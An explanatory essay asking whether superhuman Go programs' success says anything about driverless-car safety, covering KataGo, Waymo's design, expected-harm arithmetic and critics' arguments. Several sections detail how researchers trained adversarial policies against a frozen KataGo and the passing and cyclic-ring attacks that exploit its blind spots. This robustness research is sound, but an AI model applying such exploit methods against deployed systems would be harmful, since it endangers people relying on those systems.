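# Does superhuman skill at games predict safe behaviour in self-driving cars?

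## The question, and what a reader needs to know about Go programs and driverless cars

Go programs and driverless cars are both built with machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from examples or practice instead of following hand-written rules. Both are narrow AI, meaning that each does one kind of task. The best Go programs have outplayed the best humans for about a decade, and robotaxis (taxis without a human driver) now carry passengers in 15 American cities. Few people had reason to connect the two until early 2023, when news spread that an amateur had beaten one of the strongest Go programs 14 games to 1. The amateur won by slowly encircling the program's stones, which a competent human opponent would have noticed.

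In a thread on the social network Mastodon that February, Paul Cantrell granted that a blunder in a board game hurts nobody, but asked, "OK, what if it's a self-driving car?" He meant bizarre traffic situations that have a common-sense solution, such as waiting or just going around. People find such solutions without having practised them. A car that drives well all year may still kill someone if it fails in the one situation nobody foresaw. To judge whether the Go result is a reason to expect such failures, a reader needs to know roughly how Go programs and driverless cars work, and needs a way to weigh rare failures against common ones.

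### How a Go program chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to enclose more territory than the other, and stones completely surrounded by the opponent are removed from the board. A player has around 250 options at a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, according to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*. With so many options, no computer can work through every continuation.

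Modern Go programs combine a neural network with a search. A neural network is a large mathematical function, and training adjusts its numerical settings until its outputs are useful. KataGo, the program in the 2023 news, was the strongest one free to download when Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose it as their target in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Its network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The "policy head" gives each possible next move a probability of being a good one, and the "value head" estimates the chance of winning from that position.

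KataGo then looks ahead. In the procedure that its developer Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, set out, the program starts from the current position and works its way down a tree of possible continuations. At each branch it follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

score = V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average estimated result of the positions examined so far beyond that move, P is the probability from the policy head, n is the number of times the search has gone through the move, and N is the total for all moves at that branch. A move can score well because it has turned out well so far, or because the network rated it highly and the search has hardly tried it. When the program reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, evaluates it and starts again from the top. Each such descent is called a visit, so more visits mean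 a longer look ahead. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo can examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. The network guides all of this search, so if it gives a vital reply almost no probability and also misjudges the positions that follow, most of the visits will go to other moves.

The network's judgement comes from training. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from positions in strong players' games and then from games against itself. KataGo used no human games. It began with random moves and improved through self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself. Training adjusts the policy head to predict the moves that the search favoured, and the value head to predict the result of each game. A better network improves the search, which then produces better data for the next round of training.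 Wu's main run took 19 days and 4.2 million games. Wu also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of searches, so that self-play would try moves that the network would otherwise have missed.

The resulting programs are superhuman, which here means better than the best humans under normal conditions of play. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the leading players of the time, by four games to one on even terms. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo in Seoul with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points, because, he told reporters, "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He had five hours for each game and KataGo had 20 seconds for each move, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Shin resigned the first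 game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Afterwards he told reporters that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times.

Shin won by protecting his lead and playing sound Go, so the result fairly measures the wide gap in ordinary play, though three games are a small sample and a handicap match is an unusual way to measure it. The result doesn't show how KataGo fares against someone who deliberately plays badly in the way that suits it least.

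### How a driverless car gets through traffic

A Go program is given the complete, exact position, but a car must first work out what is around it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company and the leader of the American industry, starts by mapping a new area down to the kerbs and crosswalks. The car then compares this map with its sensor data to locate itself. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar builds a three-dimensional picture by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Radar measures distance and speed and works well in rain and fog. Waymo (2026) says in a description of its newest hardware that microphones pick up sirens, often before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

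The system uses this picture to predict the paths that other road users may take. A cyclist and a lorry move differently, and the software generates several possible paths for each, because there is no way to know which one the person will choose. It then plans the car's own path, including its speed and lane, and revises the plan as the scene changes.

Learned models handle many of these tasks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a main model with two parts: a fast one that fuses sensor data for immediate reactions, and a slower one that draws on general knowledge of the world. The slower part is a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire with a clear lane beside it. The car has room to pass, but the slower part can signal that it should turn around or take another route. Waymo's engineers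 have clearly considered a scene very close to the kind Cantrell had in mind.

Waymo's training differs from KataGo's. The company relied at first on recordings of human driving, and now has far more mileage from its own driverless cars. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which a system receives rewards or penalties for its actions. This takes place in a simulator where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car.

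A driverless car has two further layers that a Go program lacks. The first is a separate onboard check that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this check a hard backstop. The second is the fallback. When the car cannot continue as planned, it stops, pulls over or asks for help. For example, a second computer runs constantly in the background to bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Engineers call the stable stopped state that the car should reach a "minimal risk condition". This is all Waymo's account of its own product, and it explains what each part is for, but an outsider cannot tell from it how often the parts work as intended.

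Not all driverless cars share this design. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios pointed out that Thirumalai has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the dispute is unresolved. Evidence about neural networks in general may therefore be more relevant to some cars than to others.

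A robotaxi also works only inside a defined area and under defined conditions, which the industry calls its operational design domain. Operators can expand or shrink this domain. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that in October 2026 Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week. Earlier that year, after a recall over flooded roads, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to a letter from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. In November it stopped driving on freeways across the country after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, a step that The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* attributes to robotaxis entering active construction zones. An operator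 can therefore exclude a situation that the car would otherwise have to handle, but only if someone has recognised it as a problem.

Waymo's driverless fleet is past the experimental stage. A recall in November covered all 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*).

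### Average case, worst case and expected harm

Average-case performance is how well a system does over the situations it usually meets. Worst-case performance is how badly it can do in the situation that suits it least. A match against a champion measures something close to the average case. Neither figure is enough for deciding whether a machine is safe, because neither takes account of what a failure costs. A more useful quantity is expected harm:

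expected harm = sum over all situations s of f(s) × p(s) × c(s)

In this formula, f(s) is how often situation s occurs, p(s) is the probability that the system fails in it, and c(s) is how severe a failure there would be. Without c(s), the sum is the average failure rate. The worst case is the largest p(s), regardless of how often the situation occurs or how severe the failure would be.

The numbers below are invented. They describe two driving systems that each meet a million situations, with costs in arbitrary units.

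| Situation | Times met | Cost of one failure | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Harm from A | Harm from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 900,000 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.09% | 900 | 810 |
| Lane closed by cones | 99,900 | 5 | 1% | 1% | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Bizarre scene | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 0.19% | 0.19% | 15,895 | 105,805 |

Both systems fail 1,909 times in a million, so their average success is identical. System B is slightly better in ordinary traffic but does nearly seven times as much harm, because it fails every time in a bizarre scene that makes up one in 10,000 of the situations it meets. Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because a tester who drew 10,000 situations at random would expect to meet that scene once.

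The harm assigned to each failure matters just as much. Suppose that when either car fails in the bizarre scene, it stops and blocks the road instead of driving into danger, and that this does 20 units of harm instead of 1,000. The totals drop to 6,095 for A and 7,805 for B. System B still fails every time, but it now does only about 28 per cent more harm than A. A good fallback can make a poor worst case tolerable, though a stopped car can sometimes do serious harm, such as by blocking an ambulance.

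It is hard to say how often a driverless car will meet a situation so unusual that the system was not prepared for it, which the industry calls an edge case. A fleet can regularly meet situations that a single driver would rarely see. Waymo writes of regularly meeting "one-in-a-million" events, since its cars drive millions of miles a week. Regulators have also questioned the label. A federal official wrote in July 2026 that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", in a letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. In Go, an opponent who knows a program's weak spot can steer towards it in every game, so the program may face its worst situation in almost every game. Few people in ordinary traffic try to do that to a car.

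Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use, is a suspected cause of many strange failures. KataGo trained on positions from games between copies of itself, and an opponent who plays very differently can lead it into unfamiliar kinds of positions. A car may meet a shift when it enters a new city or when a familiar street floods. Networks often cope with things they have never seen, but a good record in the old situations is weaker evidence about the new ones.

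### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments from Go to self-driving cars tend to mix two claims. One is that beating world champions is evidence that a method will be safe elsewhere, so it deserves some trust in driving a car. The other is that a game program's strange failure is evidence of danger when the same method is used elsewhere, including in cars.

Wang and colleagues asked whether improving a system's average-case performance also gives it good worst-case performance. They found that KataGo, a Go program, was very strong on average but had a serious weakness in the worst case. The strength of game programs is therefore no longer a reason to trust a driverless car. The finding isn't necessarily a reason for alarm, though, because if skill at Go reveals little about driving, blunders at Go may reveal little about it too.

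The blunder is evidence against cars only if it is more likely in a world where cars fail dangerously in odd situations than in one where they don't. That would be true if it came from something Go programs and driverless cars share, such as neural networks' tendency to go wrong in situations unlike their training. The blunder would be much weaker evidence if its cause were specific to Go programs, such as training against copies of themselves. Cantrell warned against extrapolating from narrow domains like Go to open-ended problems like driving, and also read the failure as a symptom of gaps in deep learning, the many-layered kind of neural network that both machines use. The two positions are compatible only if the cause is shared, which depends on what went wrong inside KataGo.

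## How simple strategies beat superhuman Go programs

The programs that exposed KataGo's weakness are poor Go players. Wang and colleagues built them as adversarial policies, which are trained only to make one particular opponent blunder. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. In self-play, a program always faces an equally strong opponent, so easy tricks should come up early in training and then stop working. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training stops well short of that, and Go has far too many positions for anyone to check what weaknesses remain.

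### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player. Its advantage is that it can practise against a frozen copy of KataGo, which doesn't learn from its defeats. It can also submit any position to KataGo's network and get back the move probabilities and the estimated chance of winning. It cannot read the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access to it.

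Wang and colleagues trained the adversary much as Wu had trained KataGo, with two main changes. First, the adversary learned only from its own turns, rather than from both sides' moves as in self-play, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. Second, they changed the tree search. A normal Go program looks ahead as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. The adversary's search uses its own network for its own turns but samples KataGo's moves from KataGo's network. It can therefore find plans that work against KataGo but would fail against any sensible opponent.

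The adversary's network started from random settings, so at first it lost almost every game to a strong opponent. It could still learn from those defeats because KataGo's training method also teaches a network to predict details such as which player will end up owning each point on the board. The team began with weaker, earlier versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Later they also let KataGo search more and more. The adversary's network stayed small throughout, using about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network used to evaluate a position.

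### The passing trick

A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The first adversary takes one corner, lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board, drops a few stones into KataGo's area and passes. When KataGo, playing without search, also passes, the game ends and KataGo loses.

KataGo loses because of how computers score the board. Under the rules used in these games, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. A few stray stones from the adversary can therefore cancel most of KataGo's territory, even though KataGo could have captured them by playing on. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games this way, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

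KataGo's estimates were badly wrong in these games. After its last move in each of 250 sampled games, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent, but it won only three. With one move left, it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it lost by 86. The adversary's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can judge positions like these. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because they were very different from anything in its self-play.

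Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, because two humans would have agreed that the stray stones were lost, removed them and given KataGo the win. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) answered in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that KataGo has no inherent notion of how humans play, so its safety under human rules was largely luck. KataGo had trained on the computer rules, and the team had switched off its optional settings for human-style play. But the trick is too fragile to support much of an argument about other machines, since it stopped working once KataGo searched for 32 visits per move. The adversary also lost all 1,000 test games when KataGo was given a hand-written rule against passing while the result could still change.

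### The cyclic attack

The team then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place, and it learned the cyclic attack, which leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This attack is much harder to dismiss because it also works under human scoring. The table gives the results against KataGo with the passing rule switched off again, so the rule could not have caused KataGo's losses. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

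| KataGo's search per move | KataGo's strength in normal play | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Top-100 European player | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Well above the best humans | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Higher still | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Higher still | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are based on only 50 games, so they could be off by ten percentage points or more. They are still remarkable, because 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Training the adversary took 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent, won 94 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits.

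Wang and colleagues describe one typical game in detail. KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary played poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent. A strong human would have been just as confident in KataGo's position. At move 20 the adversary began placing a small group of stones in one quarter of the board, where they would normally be considered lost. Elsewhere it played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

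At move 74 the adversary started to use the lost block. Over more than 100 moves it slowly surrounded KataGo's stones in the upper left, which by then formed a closed ring around the block. KataGo could have rescued the ring at almost any point with a simple move that someone with a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere. The adversary's move 189 cut off the ring's last escape, and KataGo could not recover, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

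In games like this, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent until very late. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the ring is captured. KataGo uses this estimate to choose its moves, so as long as every continuation looks like a certain win, a move that saves the ring looks no better than one that gains a point elsewhere. A human who misjudged the position might feel uneasy and look again, but KataGo's estimate stays high until it is too late to save the ring. The same problem would affect any safeguard that relies on a machine's own estimate to detect a problem. A driverless car's fallback may be such a safeguard if the car's software has to decide when to use it.

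More search helps KataGo, but the adversary can still beat it. In each of ten games that KataGo lost, the team's Go expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. At the original 1,600 visits KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions, while at 500,000 visits it chose a winning one in eight. But the adversary had also trained against versions with more search, and it had learned to set longer traps. On average, the ring was beyond saving about 6.4 moves before its capture when KataGo had little search, and about 8.4 moves before when it had 10 million visits, so KataGo had to search further ahead to find the danger. The team then gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

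### Why a ring fools the network

Wu offered an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the research. It concerns liberties, the empty points next to a group of connected stones. A group with no liberties comes off the board, so judging whether a group is safe involves counting its liberties.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, a process Wu compares to a game of telephone. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding new liberties along the way. This gives the right answer for a line of stones or a branching shape. In a ring, the total can keep circulating and count the same liberties repeatedly, so a group that is about to be captured looks extremely safe.

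There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. When Wu edited positions so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, but kept the other features that mattered, the misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a real position, which broke the ring. The change altered the true score by at most a point and left the best moves the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

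Wu also attributes the weakness to the training data, in which large rings in real danger are rare. He estimates that they arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, and in top professional play one appears only every few years. A counting method that fails on rings is therefore right almost all the time, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated one. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident in the overall explanation.

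Later evidence has weakened the part of the explanation about convolutional networks. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers report training a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which does not depend on passing information from neighbour to neighbour. This program was also vulnerable to the original attack, and it lost consistently to a version of the attack retrained against it. The researchers conclude that convolutional networks are not the root cause. Both programs could have failed because rings were rare in their training games.

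The cause may be partly general and partly specific to game programs. Any neural network may learn a shortcut that works for nearly all its training examples and fails on the rest. A program that learns only by playing itself has a narrower problem, because two copies of a strong player rarely create the strange positions that a bad player would. The experiments don't show how much each problem contributed, so they don't establish how far self-driving cars share the weakness.

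### Amateurs on both sides of the board

The adversaries that beat KataGo lose to beginners. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the passing adversary twice by more than 250 points, according to *Human games*, another page of the project's website. The team let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where it ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level, after more than 2,300 games.

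The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and weak humans beat the adversary. This relation is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers looked for this pattern deliberately, because a stronger Go program would have beaten both KataGo and the humans, and its wins would have shown nothing unusual. One flaw in the test is that the adversary's search modelled its human opponents as KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of them would have changed much, because the adversary does poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

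A person could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help. In his best-known series, which PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* and other outlets reported, he won 14–1 against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and the strongest program available on KGS at the time. He captured the ring even in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another leading program, when each had 100,000 visits per move.

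Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three stones, then five, then nine, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, took a head start himself against KataGo in 2026, even after studying it for months. Afterwards he named a stylistic weakness, saying that KataGo is "too perfect" and doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind (The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026)).

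News reports correctly called Pelrine an amateur, but the word may understate his skill. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about sixth dan, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. It also describes his method in steps. The player makes a small living group inside the program's territory and lets the program surround it. Meanwhile, the player loosely surrounds the program's surrounding stones, then begins to fill their liberties. The program mostly keeps playing elsewhere, often making the small, slack moves that Go programs make when they are far ahead.

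One commenter on that post objected that the real winner was a computer, since the strategy came out of a large training run. The post's author replied that a chess player who finds a winning line with a computer's help still wins the game. Who gets the credit hardly matters for judging safety. The weakness took a lot of computation to find but was easy to exploit afterwards. KataGo had been public since 2019 and had years of good results against ordinary opponents. Professionals and enthusiasts used it constantly, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

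Other Go programs share the weakness, though the adversary found it harder to exploit in them. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). Gleave and colleagues point out that the best humans would struggle to win one game in 100 against either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. Wu gave test positions to both programs and to a third, MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged the rings. Pelrine, who could adapt as he played, won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

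Wu now describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence and found that none withstood new attacks.

### Strange failures in other game programs

Wang and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles as a place where similar failures could have dire consequences, but they concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. An older example shows that a Go program can fail against an opponent who hasn't studied its flaws. In the fourth game of their 2016 match, AlphaGo played badly after Lee Sedol's 78th move and lost, although Lee had no copy of AlphaGo to practise on and no list of its weak points. But few professionals would have found Lee's brilliant move, whereas KataGo overlooked threats that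 a beginner could see. AlphaGo's loss is therefore better evidence that a program can fail in ordinary play than that superhuman programs make beginners' mistakes.

Before anyone discovered the ring, many Go programs already struggled with ladders, chases across the board that are among the first tactics a beginner learns. Each move in a ladder is forced, but the outcome can depend on a stone at the far side of the board, dozens of moves away. Wu dealt with this by giving KataGo a hand-written ladder calculation as an extra input, but this kind of fix works only for flaws the developer already knows about. Wang and colleagues also built a board by hand on which Black can always win by connecting its groups and answering at once whenever White tries to cut between them. The plan is easy to understand, but a single mistake in a long sequence ruins it, and KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40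 per cent of the time as Black.

Chess programs have oddities too, though far milder ones. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested the superhuman program Leela Chess Zero. Nobody knows for certain how good a difficult chess position is, so the researchers looked for contradictions in the program's evaluations. For example, if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change the position's value, so a program that gives the two versions very different values must be wrong about at least one.

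Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns and compared the evaluations after rotating or mirroring each board. The evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, or about 180 positions. When they swapped the two sides' pieces in 400,000 positions from a database of real games, the evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in only about one in 10,000. In one large contradiction, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Its estimate fell to zero after that move, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

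Eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An automated method that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradiction worse found up to nine times as many contradictions as random sampling. Both results resemble those in Go, where more search reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and deliberate testing found failures that ordinary play had missed. However, a program can misjudge a few positions in every 10,000 and still be extremely hard to beat, and the chess study had no opponent who could bring about such a position at will and win from it.

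Simulated football provides a case further from board games. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, examined TiZero, a program that controls ten players of a team of eleven. TiZero had trained for 45 days, partly through self-play, and had beaten earlier methods by a wide margin. The researchers wanted to find situations in which a different program would do better in its place. For a given starting arrangement of the players and the ball, they measured

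regret = V(other program against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero)

where V is 1 if the first-named side scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores. A positive value means that the other program did better than TiZero from the same position. The comparison programs were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots, so most of them were weaker players overall.

The search divided the pitch into 160 zones and grouped arrangements of the players and ball by the zone the ball was in. It started from random arrangements, shifted the players and the ball slightly, and kept a new arrangement if it produced more regret than the one already stored for that zone and comparison program. It averaged the results of four attempts at each arrangement, because chance affects the outcome of a shot. The search found arrangements in which TiZero handled the offside rule badly, was ineffective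 close to the opponent's goal, or scored own goals. Samvelyan later made the work a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024).

TiZero learned a game with continuous movement and teamwork, unlike Go, so its failures make it less likely that strange blunders are a quirk of Go. They are weaker evidence than KataGo's failures about how often such blunders would occur in practice, because the researchers could place the players anywhere, including in positions that might never arise in a real match. KataGo's opponents had to reach every winning position by legal moves from the start of the game.

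## The view that game failures are a warning about cars

People drew lessons about cars from Go before anyone had beaten KataGo with a ring. In 2019 the blogger Mike the Mad Biologist, in *AI, Go, and Self-Driving Cars*, recalled that AlphaGo's moves had astonished Lee Sedol, and worried that a car's mistakes might be just as alien. When a person causes a crash, others can usually understand the error and make the street safer, but they may not be able to do that if a machine was driving. AlphaGo won that match, though, so its strange moves showed only that it played unlike a person. KataGo's defeats later provided the example the argument had lacked, of a superhuman program making choices that were both strange and plainly wrong.

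### Cantrell's argument

Cantrell made the case in a series of short posts and refined it in replies to readers. Put in order, the steps are:

1. A program that beats the best humans at Go lost to a tactic that would be painfully obvious to a human player.
2. The failure comes from a gap in how deep learning systems learn, so making them bigger will not be enough to close it.
3. Driving is an open-ended problem, and drivers sometimes meet situations that are totally bizarre but have a common-sense solution.
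4. A program that misses the obvious solution loses a game, but a car that misses it can kill someone.
5. Success in a narrow domain such as Go is therefore no basis for expecting a machine to drive safely.

The conclusion would still hold even if KataGo's weakness had a cause found only in Go. The further warning that cars will fail dangerously assumes that cars have the same gap and that traffic will expose it.

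One of Cantrell's readers, Erik Wessel, pointed to research in which a neural network worked out a general rule for addition from a sparse set of examples. Cantrell agreed that it would be false to say that machines can't generalise or handle novel situations. Cantrell's "fuzzier" claim was that nobody knows in advance which part of a task will be hard for a machine, so people should expect machine learning to impress them and then fail at something that looks easy.

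Popular versions dropped this limit. ZME Science wrote that artificial systems cannot react to situations they are not prepared for, and compared KataGo's failure to a hypothetical car hitting a tree because its bark was a certain colour. Cantrell's more careful version is easier to defend but harder to test, since it gives no failure rate. It would fit a car that failed once after handling a thousand strange scenes as well as one that failed in every strange scene.

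Cantrell made one testable prediction in the thread. When a reader suggested that adversarial testing might solve the problem, Cantrell replied that it helps, but that using deep learning in critical systems would leave engineers "playing endless whack-a-mole with failures we have trouble anticipating". Cantrell argued that people are bad at guessing where the gaps are, and that a computer had been needed to find the one in KataGo. Adam Gleave, one of the Go researchers, made a similar forecast in 2024, after three kinds of defence had failed. He told Scientific American that such flaws would be difficult to eliminate, and that if researchers could not fix them in a domain as simple as Go, they had little prospect of fixing similar ones in chatbots in the near term.

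### What researchers and other critics added

The Go researchers, Gleave and colleagues, thought it unwise as of 2023 to use AI systems in any security-critical role, where somebody has a motive to attack them. For safety-critical roles, where the danger is accidents, they asked for "serious caution". They reasoned that capable systems often learn representations that hold up only under familiar conditions, and that real conditions will always differ somewhat from training. A driverless car belongs mainly in the safety-critical group, so their advice implies caution about cars rather than a ban.

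Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the Go paper, told a US Senate subcommittee about the result in July 2023. Researchers had known for years that changing a few pixels, in ways a person cannot see, can make an image-recognition system mistake one object for another. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) calls such images in some sense "unnatural". The Go attack was different because it used only legal moves. Russell concluded that deep learning systems may sometimes only appear superhuman, because they may fail to generalise to situations unlike their training data.

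This is stronger evidence than the doctored images, which a sceptic could dismiss as something no car will meet on a street. A strange sequence of legal moves is closer to real driving, where other road users can act lawfully but strangely. Russell's testimony overstated one detail by crediting the win to "an average human player". The winner, Kellin Pelrine, was a strong amateur who had studied the attack.

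The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote about Pelrine's victory in a newsletter post, *David beats Go-liath*. He recalled having wondered how AlphaGo would cope with weird styles of play, which he compared to the edge cases that have plagued driverless cars. Gleave told him that the team had first built a board by hand that KataGo completely misjudged, and that once they knew it had such blind spots, finding a way to exploit one "wasn't that hard".

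Marcus concluded that "we can never be sure" such systems can extend what they know to new situations. That is true, but we can't be sure a newly licensed teenager can either, so certainty is too high a standard for any driver.

### Why skill at Go says so little about general ability

One of Cantrell's readers recommended *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), which explains why people are tempted to extrapolate from games. The paper describes four mistaken assumptions, the first being that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People who see a machine do something amazing in one area often assume that the whole field has moved that much closer to human-like ability.

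The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus and Mitchell see common sense as the obstacle that narrow successes do not remove. It includes the everyday knowledge of objects and people that a driver uses to decide whether to wait or go around.

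Mitchell adds that the difficulty of a task for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and Mitchell asks, "Challenging for whom?" Go is hard for people but turned out to be relatively easy for computers. Walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone takes people little thought but is very hard for machines, and driving has a lot in common with it. Someone who ranks tasks by human difficulty will put Go above driving and wrongly expect driving to be simple for a program that has mastered Go.

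Mitchell opened the paper with the failed predictions that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020. Robotaxis have since arrived, so that example now shows only a delay. Their arrival doesn't show that games and driving lie on a single scale of ability, however, because companies did not get there by building better and better game players. An online critique, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but argues that tasks come in families, and that solving one task can quickly lead to solving the rest of its family. Its example is DeepMind's rapid move from AlphaGo to MuZero, a program that learned several games without being given their rules. The disagreement about cars therefore depends on whether driving belongs to the same family as Go.

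In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. In people the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and that ability will help with other things. We can't infer the same ability from a machine's skill, because its developers can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. KataGo's main training run, for example, included 4.2 million games, which a person could match only by playing about 144 games every day for 80 years.

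Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. He also distinguishes degrees of generalisation:

- **Local generalisation** is handling new examples of a familiar kind, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs that the system has not seen before.
- **Broad generalisation** is handling a wide category of tasks without further human help, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen.
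- **Extreme generalisation** is handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones, as people can.

Chollet's example of broad generalisation is a "level 5" self-driving car, the industry's term for one that could drive anywhere a person could. In 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had achieved broad generalisation. Even a match against a world champion tests mainly local generalisation, because KataGo trained against copies of itself, which play sound Go as champions do. Robotaxis don't have to reach level 5, since each works only in a limited area, but they can still meet a scene there that their developers did not foresee.

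Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers too. A system may handle a situation it has never met only because its developers foresaw it and wrote a rule. Chollet reserves the term "developer-aware generalisation" for success in situations that neither the system nor its developers had met. Engineers have many ways to deal with a hazard they foresee, so Cantrell's doubt is about developer-aware generalisation. Counting miles driven on familiar streets doesn't measure this ability directly, and a better test would use scenes that the engineers had never seen.

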